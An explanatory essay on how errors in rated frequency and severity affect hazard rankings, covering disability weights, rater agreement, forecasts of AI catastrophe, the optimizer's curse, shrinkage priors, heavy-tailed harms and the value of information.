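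That result is extreme. The economist Richard Carson, who defends this kind of survey, reviewed similar experiments in 1997 and found that in most of them people do offer more money for larger benefits. But the increase can still be far less than proportional to the benefit. The amounts may also reflect people's support for a good cause more than their judgement of how much harm it would prevent.

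An analyst can avoid much of the problem by asking raters how bad the harm is for one person, then taking the number of people affected from a separate estimate. The disability weights work this way. They also leave out duration, and the 2015 study tested whether this affected the results by telling some respondents that each condition lasted a week and others that it lasted a lifetime. The two sets of results correlated at 0.98. Salomon and colleagues conclude that the comparison between two conditions doesn't depend on how long they last, but respondents would have produced the same result if they had ignored the duration.

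### AI incidents, and AI models as raters

Studies of AI harm have so far measured agreement on small samples. In two of them, annotators agreed less about severity than about what happened. In *ICAT* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can predict physical accidents, three annotators labelled how each accident began, what triggered it and how severe the outcome was. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.93 for the beginning, 0.89 for the trigger and 0.72 for the severity. Coders in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, checked their agreement on 150 of them. It was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for flagging the worst cases.

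None of these figures can be converted into an error factor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has severity ratings for 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ordinal, so a disagreement of one level could mean a twofold or a hundredfold difference in severity.

Members of the public agree much less. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), six or seven people rated each of 234 short stories about future AI harms for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. Agreement between raters averaged 0.07, barely above chance. The researchers then had 109 people rate 18 stories about political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news, giving about 36 ratings per story. If two individual raters' scores correlate at only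 0.07, the averages from two groups of 36 should still correlate at about 0.73, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

The researchers wanted a language model to replace the human raters because their simulation needed far more ratings than people could supply. Ratings from their best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated with the human ratings of the 18 stories at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected, and 0.62 for plausibility. On severity, the model matched the crowd about as well as a second crowd might have, but with only 18 stories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also state that the ratings measure perceived harm.

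Two Claude models gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini. But the drop in harm between each original story and a version with a new policy in force did not differ significantly between the models, so the gap in scores did not matter for the researchers' purpose of comparing policies. It could matter in an expected-harm ranking, where severity scores need a correct zero.

Language models can also be harsher than experts. *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes doctors' notes, compared severity grades from a pair of language models with those of a physician. They agreed exactly on 14 of 20 items and never differed by more than one grade. But of the seven items the models graded as critical, the physician gave only three that grade, even though the study used the lower grade whenever the two models disagreed. The sample was small, and the only physician was an author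 of the study who had written the grading rules, so the result points to a possible bias but doesn't reliably measure its size.

Language models can react to trivial changes in a question too. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points by altering only the format of the prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation. The model was small by current standards and the task was classification, so the figure may not apply to severity ratings by newer models. Anyone who uses a model as a rater can easily test for this by describing each hazard in several equivalent ways and comparing the ratings. The descriptions must be equivalent because a good rater should react to relevant new information, which is why the weight for deafness rose in 2015.

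### Probabilities in words and in numbers

Many raters give probabilities in words, and readers often interpret those words differently than the rater intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Their answers were too close to 50%, even when they could look up the official definitions. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers' answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words.

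A bias towards 50% distorts small probabilities most in relative terms. Rating a 95% probability as 80% is an error by a factor of 1.2, while rating a 5% probability as 20% is an error by a factor of 4. The bias therefore inflates the expected harm (probability times severity) of rare hazards far more than it shrinks that of common ones.

Numerical probabilities can be wrong as well. Researchers test them by checking their **calibration**. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that American weather forecasters were close to well calibrated when predicting rain. Those forecasters make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right.

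People without such practice do much worse, especially when they feel sure. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten, so they understated their chance of error by a factor of over a hundred. Someone who rates the probability of an accident at one in a thousand because they feel almost certain it won't happen may be making the same mistake.

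In a 1978 study closer to hazard ranking, Lichtenstein and colleagues told people how many Americans died each year from one cause and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 others. People overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes. They judged accidents and diseases to be about equally deadly, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people. These were familiar hazards with good official statistics. Averaging the answers did not remove the error, because most people erred in the same direction.

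### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The best-known comparison of forecasters on catastrophes that have never happened is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or general catastrophic risk. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

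The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups' estimates barely converged over months of argument.

The experts' and superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 or more. "Wrong" here means different from the probability that the best available reasoning would support, since an event that happens once or never has no frequency to compare with. For a nuclear catastrophe, the experts' median was 8% and the superforecasters' 4%. AI therefore ranks above nuclear war by the medians of each subject's experts, but below it by the superforecasters' medians.

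A later project of the institute found a much wider gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people because they disagreed strongly about AI. The median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more. Because of how the participants were selected, the gap isn't typical of forecasters in general, but both groups contained careful people who had discussed the evidence at length.

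Results on the tournament's short-term questions do not settle whether 12% or 2.13% is closer to the truth. In 2025, the institute checked those questions and found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July of that year. However, people who were more accurate in the short term did not have systematically higher or lower forecasts of catastrophe.

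Waiting to see what happens would do little to show whose forecasts are more accurate. Superforecasters gave a probability of about 98% to reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and experts gave 88%. If no catastrophe occurs, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Checking calibration requires many comparable cases, especially when the probabilities are small. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in a thousand years, researchers would need about 3,000 years of observation without one, perhaps from 300 similar plants over ten years. They can't test forecasts of AI catastrophe this way because they have only one civilisation to observe.

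### What averaging removes

Averaging a panel's ratings removes some kinds of error and leaves others untouched. On a logarithmic scale, where a factor becomes an amount to add, rater $r$'s rating of hazard $h$ is

$$\log(\text{rating}) = \log(\text{true value}) + c + b_h + e_{hr}.$$

The term $c$ is the shared error, which is the same for every hazard. The whole panel's mistake about hazard $h$ is $b_h$, and the rater's personal noise is $e_{hr}$. If the noise is independent between raters, averaging $n$ raters' ratings divides its typical size by $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging does not reduce $c$ or $b_h$.

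Suppose that personal noise typically throws a rating off by a factor of 4. Averaging 25 raters reduces this to a factor of about 1.3. But if the whole panel also tends to be wrong by a factor of 2 on each hazard, the total error is still a factor of about 2.1, and 100 raters only reduce it to about 2.0. After the first few dozen raters, improving the descriptions is a better use of money than enlarging the panel.

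Misreading a rating form can produce either $c$ or $b_h$. If raters misunderstand the loss unit, the error affects every hazard equally and belongs in $c$. If they rate how wrong an act is when the form asks how harmful it is, ratings may rise for fraud and fall for accidents, so that error belongs in $b_h$. The error about deafness also belongs in $b_h$, because it left the ratings of most other conditions unchanged.

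Agreement between raters is evidence only that $e_{hr}$ is small. People who read the same incomplete description, or the same news, can agree closely on a wrong answer. *ICAT* notes that agreement among its three annotators does not establish that their labels are correct. Agreement reached after discussion is even weaker evidence. The coders in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* settled on final labels by discussing their disagreements, so the paper rightly reports their agreement before discussion. A Delphi study, such as the MIT-led one behind the 2026 ranking of AI risks, likewise lets experts see the group's answers before they revise their own. A hundred identical ratings from one language model count as a single opinion, because every copy of the model has the same training.

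### Error factors for ordinary and unprecedented hazards

For ordinary hazards, the evidence suggests that when a large panel rates severity from careful descriptions, errors of up to roughly a factor of 2 or 3 are normal. Three quarters of the Japanese weights were within a factor of 2 of the global ones, and nine tenths were within a factor of 3. A poor description or translation can raise the error for a particular hazard to a factor of 6 or even 10. Frequencies that people estimate from memory can be wrong by similar amounts or more, though an analyst with access to accident records can avoid much of that error. If severity and frequency are each typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the two errors are unrelated, their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly 5.

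For unprecedented hazards, existing studies set a minimum on the size of the error but no maximum. The tournament implies that one group's median probability of AI catastrophe was wrong by a factor of at least 2.4, and the 2024 project implies a factor of at least 13 for one of two groups that disagreed strongly. Severity ratings add further error, because a description of something that has never happened is bound to leave things out. Even for deafness, which doctors understand well, one omission from the description made the severity weight more than six times too low. An analyst who says that a rating for an unprecedented hazard is correct to within a factor of ten is assuming something that no existing study can confirm.

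## How much error does it take to reverse a ranking?

Whether rating errors reverse the ranking of two hazards depends on the size of the errors and the gap between the hazards' expected harms. Suppose every frequency and severity rating is typically wrong by a factor of 3. Two hazards whose expected harms differ by 25% will then be ranked in the wrong order almost half the time. If their expected harms differ a hundredfold, this happens about one time in fifty.

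### The chance of reversing one pair

Take two hazards, the first with a true expected harm $R$ times as large as the second's. In logarithms, an analyst's estimate $\hat{E}$ of a true expected harm $E$ is

$$\ln \hat{E} = \ln E + e_f + e_s,$$

where $e_f$ is the log error in the frequency and $e_s$ the log error in the severity. Assume that all these errors are independent and that each follows a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the errors themselves lognormal. The variances of independent errors add, so the log error of the product has standard deviation

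$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_s^2}.$$

Subtracting the second hazard's log estimate from the first's gives $\ln R$ plus the difference between two such errors, which has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. A rank reversal happens when the total is negative, so

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\ln R}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$.

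Here a "typical error of a factor of 3" means that the log error has a standard deviation of ln 3, so about two thirds of ratings are within a factor of 3 of the truth and 95% are within a factor of about 9. If both inputs are this uncertain, $\sigma$ is 1.55 and $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ is 2.20. For a tenfold gap, ln 10 is 2.30, so the chance of reversal is Φ(−2.30/2.20) = Φ(−1.05), or 15%.

| True ratio R | Typical error in each input: factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
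|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 38% | 44% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

The 31% appears twice because the chance of reversal depends only on the ratio between the logarithm of the gap between the hazards and the logarithm of the typical error in one input. When the gap equals the error, the chance is 31%, whether both are a factor of 2 or both are a factor of 10.

By the same formula, keeping the chance of reversal below 10% requires the typical error in each input to be below a factor of 1.3 for a twofold gap in expected harm, 2.5 for a tenfold gap and 6 for a hundredfold gap. Large panels rating ordinary hazards from careful descriptions often err by a factor of 2 or 3, so they can usually order hazards that differ tenfold but not those that differ twofold.

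When one input is much less accurate than the other, it accounts for nearly all the error in their product. If severity is typically wrong by a factor of 10 and frequency by a factor of 3, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 13. Perfect frequency data would only reduce that to 10.

### The four hazards, and longer lists

Suppose the listed expected harms of the four invented hazards (10, 8, 2 and 0.5 units a year) are the true values, and a panel's rating of each input is typically off by a factor of 3.

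| Pair | True ratio | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.25 | 46% |
| A and C | 5 | 23% |
| A and D | 20 | 9% |
| B and C | 4 | 26% |
| B and D | 16 | 10% |
| C and D | 4 | 26% |

On average, the panel puts 1.4 of the six pairs in the wrong order. Its ranking of A and B gives almost no information about which is higher, but when it ranks A above D, it is right ten times out of eleven.

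Neighbouring hazards are closer together on a longer list. If twenty hazards are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 units a year, each is only 1.44 times as harmful as the next. The panel would then have a 43% chance of reversing two neighbours, but would reverse the first and last hazards less than once in a thousand. Such a list can reliably separate the top few hazards from the bottom few even though most of the exact ranks are wrong.

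Suppose the hazards' true expected harms are also lognormal, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their logs. The correlation between true and estimated logs is then $r = \tau/\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the chance that the estimates reverse a randomly chosen pair is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. If the hazards typically differ from the middle of the list by a factor of 10, errors of a factor of 3 in each input reverse 19% of pairs. Errors of a factor of 10 reverse 30%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

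### Errors that are not independent

Shared error cancels because it adds the same amount to both log estimates, and partly shared error cancels in part. If the errors for two hazards have correlation $\rho$, the denominator in the formula becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $\rho$ = 0.5, the chance of reversing a tenfold gap falls from 15% to 7%. Errors are probably more correlated for hazards of the same kind, so a panel may order two kinds of cyberattack more reliably than a cyberattack and a pandemic.

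A reversal is more likely when the errors in the two ratings of a hazard are positively correlated. A rater who dreads a hazard may overrate both its frequency and its severity, and the two errors then compound. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of reversing a tenfold gap would rise from 15% to 23%.

All this assumes that the analyst knows $\sigma$. Suppose the typical error in each input is equally likely to be a factor of 1.5 or a factor of 6. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is still 3. Averaging the two cases gives a 31% chance of reversing a twofold gap, a 13% chance for a tenfold gap and a 5% chance for a hundredfold gap. The chance for a hundredfold gap was 2% when the error was known to be a factor of 3, and nearly all of the 5% comes from the case where the error is a factor of 6. Uncertainty about the size of the errors therefore matters most for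 the pairs with the largest gaps, whose rankings looked safest.

### The optimizer's curse

The hazard with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overrated, because an overestimate helps a hazard reach the top of the list. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a choice among three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is right on average and has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

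The effect is smaller when the options really differ, but the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction* (2007) reports an error in the original simulation. When neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. At two standard errors apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

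In a ranking of hazards, the "disappointment" is good news, because the top hazard tends to be less harmful than its rating. The gap can also be much larger. Suppose three hazards have the same true expected harm, and both inputs have typical errors of a factor of 3. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.7 times too high. With thirty equal hazards, it will be about 24 times too high, because there are more chances for a large overestimate. This error will affect anyone who compares the top estimate with a fixed limit or uses it to set a budget.

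In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with a reader who compared the curse to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. Gelman stresses that choosing the highest estimate can still be the best policy even if that estimate is too high. This defence works when all the estimates are equally precise, because correcting them then doesn't change their order. When some are much less precise than others, the imprecise ones tend to collect at both ends of the list, and a proper correction can change the order.

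### Shrinking the estimates

The usual correction, called shrinkage, is to move each estimate towards a value that was plausible before anyone rated the hazard. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the expected harm of hazards of this general kind, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the rating. The result is the posterior distribution. Estimates based on less precise ratings move further towards the prior.

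Suppose that the log expected harms have a normal prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that a rating $x$ has a log error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The posterior is also normal, with

$$\text{mean} = wx + (1-w)m, \qquad \text{variance} = w\sigma^2, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Raters estimate the yearly harm from two new hazards, X and Y, on a scale of powers of ten. The prior has mean 0 (1 unit of harm a year) and standard deviation 1 (a factor of 10). Raters put X at 2 (100 units) with a standard error of 1, and Y at 1.5 (about 32 units) with a standard error of 0.3. The weight $w$ is 0.5 for X and 0.92 for Y, so the posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5 for X, and mean 1.38 and variance 0.083 for Y.

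Converting the posterior means of the logs back to the original units gives posterior medians of 10 for X and 24 for Y. The mean of the possible expected harms is higher than the median, because a tenfold underestimate adds more harm than a tenfold overestimate removes. For a lognormal distribution whose base-10 logarithm has variance $v$, the mean is the median multiplied by $10^{v \ln(10)/2}$, which gives 38 for X and 30 for Y.

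| Way of ranking | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 100 | 32 | X |
| Posterior median | 10 | 24 | Y |
| Posterior mean | 38 | 30 | X |

The posterior mean gives the expected-harm order. Expected harm is an average over everything that could happen, including the possibility that the frequency or severity is much higher than the rating. Of a thousand hazards with the same evidence as X, about half would do less than 10 units of harm a year, but one in forty would do more than 240, and the average would be close to 38. A thousand hazards like Y would average about 30, so removing all the hazards like X would prevent more harm.

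Y is still probably the more harmful of the two, since there is only a 31% chance that X's true expected harm exceeds Y's. An analyst who ranks by the mean puts X first because X would exceed Y by a lot if it turned out to be the worse hazard, and so accepts a 69% chance of a rank reversal. Minimising expected harm is therefore a different goal from minimising the number of reversals.

### Where the prior comes from

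A small error in the prior could reverse X's lead on posterior means. If the prior's standard deviation were below about 0.92 instead of 1, X's estimate would shrink enough for Y to lead. No one can know the spread of an unfamiliar class of hazards that precisely.

One approach is to estimate the prior from the list itself, using a hierarchical model. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler used one, as did he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in a 2007 paper on a related problem. The estimates vary partly because the true values differ and partly because of error, so subtracting the error variance from the variance of the estimates leaves the variance of the true values.

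If we treat the values on the four-hazard list as estimates instead of true values, error alone could explain their differences. The values typically differ from their average (on a logarithmic scale) by a factor of 4.0. If both inputs are typically wrong by a factor of 3, we would expect a spread of 4.7 even if all four hazards were equally harmful. Four hazards are too few to estimate the true spread well, so this does not show that they are equally harmful, but the ratings alone give little reason to think they differ.

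The prior also affects how far to trust an estimated gap. The reversal formula uses the true ratio, but an analyst has only an estimate, which is probably exaggerated. If the true values and the errors have the same spread, an estimated tenfold gap has a 23% chance of being in the wrong direction, whereas a true tenfold gap has a 15% chance of being reversed in the estimates.

The essay *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* objects that these Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people don't understand the uncertainty well. The essay is about choosing what to fund, and it argues against expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities. A made-up prior can indeed give a false impression of rigour, but using the raw estimates doesn't avoid the problem, because ranking by them amounts to ranking by medians under a prior so wide that it treats 1 unit and 1 billion units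 as equally plausible. It makes more sense to try several priors and see which pairs keep their order. In this case, the order of X and Y depends on the prior.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

A dispute about the probability of an AI catastrophe was largely about which average to use. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that breaks the path to catastrophe into steps. Bates asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, to estimate the probability of each of six steps, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented and that the earlier steps have happened. One step is that AI systems with the power to do a lot of damage go on to disempower humanity permanently.

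Multiplying the group's average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, close to the 23.2% average when Bates asked for the overall probability directly. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. The result was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. One low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, before the sixth step is counted.

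Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product.) The arithmetic mean of the same simulated probabilities is about 9.7%. A hazard as severe as AI, with a well-established probability of 5%, would rank above AI by the first figure and below it by the second.

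An expected-harm ranking should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, as a simple case shows. Suppose a factory ships equal numbers of two kinds of valve that look the same, one with a 1% chance of failing and the other with a 49% chance. About 250 of every 1,000 valves will fail, so the chance that any given valve fails is 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and an engineer who used it would plan for 90 failures and have far too few spares.

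Bates describes the simulations as possible worlds with different levels of risk. When each world has a stated chance of being the real one, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean across the worlds. There is a good case for using the geometric mean in a different task, combining several people's forecasts of the same event, where each forecast is evidence about a single probability. The geometric mean gives due weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which the arithmetic mean almost ignores, and it has been more accurate in some large comparisons of forecasts.

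Switching to the arithmetic mean does not fix the simulations, because they also treat a person's answers to different steps as unrelated. Suppose one respondent gives all six steps 20% and another gives them all 95%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 74%, which average 37%. If a simulation instead picks each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the average product is only 3.6%. The effect was smaller in Bates's survey, where keeping each person's six answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.7% to about 17%, and the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3%.

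Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why those answers are correlated. If optimists are optimistic at every step because they expect AI to develop differently, mixing their answers with a pessimist's produces scenarios that nobody believes. If they are merely careless in the same direction each time, mixing might distort the results less. The choice of steps matters too. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that such models face uncertainty about the set of possible states of the world, which resampling the existing answers cannot capture.

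Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave Bates's essay a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates is right that the spread of possible risks contains information that a single number omits, and that people may want different plans for a low-risk world and a high-risk one. However, an expected-harm ranking uses only the arithmetic mean.

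### When the mean is infinite

The arithmetic mean sometimes has no finite value. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can happen with climate change. Scientists have limited data on how much the planet will warm, so they are unsure about the spread of the possible values as well as the centre. Averaging over an unknown spread can turn a normal distribution into Student's *t* distribution, which has heavier tails, so extreme values are more likely. In Weitzman's model, losses grow so quickly in the tail that there is no limit to how much people should be willing to give up to protect the future, a result he called the dismal theorem.

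The same thing can happen with harm ratings. Suppose an analyst estimates $\sigma$ by checking the panel's ratings of twenty hazards with known expected harms. Under a standard method for handling the uncertainty in that estimate, the log of a new hazard's expected harm follows a *t* distribution. The probability of a very large log shrinks only as a power of its size, while the harm grows exponentially with the log, so the mean is infinite. This is true of every hazard the panel rates, so the hazards can't be ranked by their means. Checking more hazards doesn't help, because the tail still shrinks only as a power for any finite number of them.

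The most common reply is that no harm is infinite. A hazard can't kill more people than exist, so the analyst can cap severity. This makes the mean finite, but its value may depend almost entirely on the cap. Suppose the chance that a hazard does more than $x$ units of harm is $1/\sqrt{x}$ for any $x$ above 1. Its median harm is 4 units. Its mean is 199 units with a cap of 10,000 and 1,999 units with a cap of a million. A hazard known to cause 500 units would rank above it with the first cap and below it with the second, although the chance of exceeding any level of harm below 10,000 units is the same under both caps.

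William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem needs special assumptions, including that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Robert Pindyck showed that if this harm has a limit, a distribution with thin tails can justify as much spending on prevention as one with heavy tails. Both replies make infinite answers less of a concern, but the argument then depends on how severe the very worst outcomes would be, which is where people have the least evidence.

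An analyst can sometimes rank two hazards even when both have infinite mean harm. If one hazard is more likely than the other to exceed any given level of harm, it ranks higher under any cap on harm that doesn't erase the difference between them. If the order depends on the cap, the analyst should report the cap along with the ranking.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Rankings of schools and hospitals have the same problem with noisy estimates. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued in 1996 that these rankings should show the uncertainty in each institution's rank, which is often so large that readers can't tell most institutions apart.

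We can estimate the uncertainty in each rank by simulating the true values many times and ranking the hazards each time. For the four hazards, we again treat the listed values as estimates, with typical errors of a factor of 3 in each input and a very wide prior. A then comes first in about 47% of simulations, B in 40%, C in 11% and D in 2%. A, the top-rated hazard, comes last in about 4%, so a 95% interval for its rank covers all four ranks.

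Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm published a more cautious method in 2024. It compares every pair of hazards and allows for some differences looking convincing by chance when there are many comparisons. A hazard's best possible rank is one more than the number of hazards clearly more harmful than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of hazards minus the number clearly less harmful than it.

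If the typical error in each input is a factor of 3, a simple version of this method requires two hazards' estimates to differ by a factor of about 330 before the analyst can call one clearly worse. The largest gap among the four hazards is a factor of 20, so any hazard could have any rank. If better data cut the typical error to a factor of 1.5, the required gap would fall to a factor of 8.5. A and B could then each rank anywhere from first to third, D could be third or fourth, and C could still have any rank. To separate A from B, the analyst would need a typical error of about 4% in each input.

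Some real rankings are less uncertain than this. Mogstad and colleagues found that conclusions about which countries do best and worst in international tests of reading, mathematics and science were fairly robust. They also found narrow intervals when ranking the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States by social mobility. The ranking became much less informative when they included all the zones, because a longer list has more entries with similar values and smaller zones have less data.

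When people rate hazards by judgement, the intervals also depend on how the analyst estimates $\sigma$. For school test scores, statisticians can calculate the sampling error from the number of pupils. For hazards, an analyst who estimates $\sigma$ from the disagreement within a panel leaves out the mistakes that the panel members share, so the interval for a hazard's rank can be narrow and in the wrong place.

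## When does a wrong ranking still lead to a good decision?

A rank reversal does damage only when someone acts on it, and the damage depends on how much the two hazards differ in expected harm. Suppose the plant in the running example can eliminate only one hazard. Hazard A has an expected harm of 10 units a year, B has 8, and D has 0.5. Eliminating B instead of A prevents 2 fewer units of harm a year, while eliminating D instead of A prevents 9.5 fewer.

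### The cost of confusing two hazards

Decision theorists call this loss **regret**, which is the value of the best available choice, given the facts, minus the value of the actual choice. The expected regret of trusting a panel's ratings is the regret times the chance of a reversal, which comes from the formula for a single pair.

| Hazards compared | Regret if the panel reverses them | Expected regret if each input is typically wrong by a factor of 3 | By a factor of 10 |
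|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A and C | 8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| A and D | 9.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With errors of a factor of 3, the panel reverses A and B almost half the time, but the expected regret is less than 1 unit a year. It reverses A and C half as often, but the expected regret is twice as large. Larger errors barely change the results for A and B, because the panel was already close to guessing their order. But they triple the expected regret for A and D, whose order had seemed fairly reliable with the smaller errors.

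A wrong ranking does little damage when two hazards are about equally harmful, but an analyst sees only estimates of the harm. Suppose two hazards get identical ratings, each input is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the analyst has no other evidence. There is then an even chance that one hazard is at least 4.4 times as harmful as the other. If the typical error is a factor of 10, there is an even chance that the difference is at least 22-fold. A tie between two poor estimates therefore doesn't show that the choice is unimportant, and it may be worth gathering more evidence.

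### What better information is worth

Suppose an organisation can afford only one of two safety programmes, A and B (the letters don't refer to hazards A and B). Programme B will certainly avoid 20 units of harm. Programme A has an 80% chance of avoiding 5 units and a 20% chance of avoiding 60.

| | A does badly (80%) | A does well (20%) | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 5 | 60 | 16 |
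| Programme B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The better programme in each case | 20 | 60 | 28 |

On this evidence the organisation should choose B. If it could learn beforehand how well A would do, it would choose A in the good case and B in the bad one, and would avoid 28 units on average. The difference of 8 is the **value of perfect information**. In general, if $V(a,\theta)$ is the value of choice $a$ when the facts are $\theta$,

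$$\text{VPI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(a,\theta)\big].$$

The expected value of perfect information always equals the expected regret of the best choice on present evidence. If there is a 20% chance that A would have done well, and choosing B would then have a regret of 40, the expected regret of choosing B is 0.2 × 40 = 8.

Now suppose A's better outcome is 18 instead of 60. The organisation still doesn't know whether A would avoid 5 units or 18, but B is better in both cases, so perfect information is worth nothing. It has value only when A's better outcome exceeds 20. At 80, A and B have the same expected value and the information is worth 12. Above 80 the organisation should choose A, and the value stays at 12 because the information then changes the choice only when A would avoid 5 units.

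A weak study can be worthless even when perfect information would be valuable. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, both when A would do well and when A would do badly. A favourable result raises the chance that A does well from 20% to 50% and A's expected value to 32.5, so the organisation switches from B to A and gains 12.5 units. Favourable results come up 32% of the time, so the study is worth 4 units. If the study is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises A's expected value to exactly 20, the same as B's, so the organisation gains nothing by ordering the study.

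Some people use regret itself as a decision rule. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here the rule picks A, whose largest regret is 15, compared with 40 for B. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it would still pick A if A had a one-in-a-million chance of doing well. It may suit someone who has no idea of the probabilities, but anyone with an expected-harm ranking must already have estimated them.

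### Harm avoided per unit of cost

An organisation with a budget chooses between measures, such as a sprinkler system or a second inspector. The size of the hazard is only one of three numbers it needs to compare them:

$$\text{harm avoided per unit of cost} = \frac{\text{expected harm} \times \text{share of it removed}}{\text{cost}}.$$

A measure that cuts a hazard rated at 100 units of harm by 10% avoids 10 units, and one that halves a hazard rated at 40 avoids 20. At the same price, the first measure would be the better buy only if the larger hazard's true harm were above 200 units. A panel could therefore rate that hazard at 100 when its true harm is 190, or swap its rank with that of a third hazard, without affecting this choice. But if the first measure cost a third as much as the second, it would avoid more harm for the money.

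Shared error in the harm ratings cancels here too, but the fraction of harm a measure removes is often a guess as well. If that guess is also typically wrong by a factor of 3, the typical error in the estimate of harm avoided rises from a factor of nearly 5 to nearly 7.

Buying measures in order of harm avoided per unit of cost works well when each measure costs little compared with the budget. Expensive measures can leave money unspent. Suppose the budget is 10, one measure costs 6 and avoids 30 units of harm, and two others cost 5 each and avoid 22 and 21 units. The first has the best ratio, but buying it leaves only 4, which isn't enough for either of the others. Buying the other two instead avoids 43 units.

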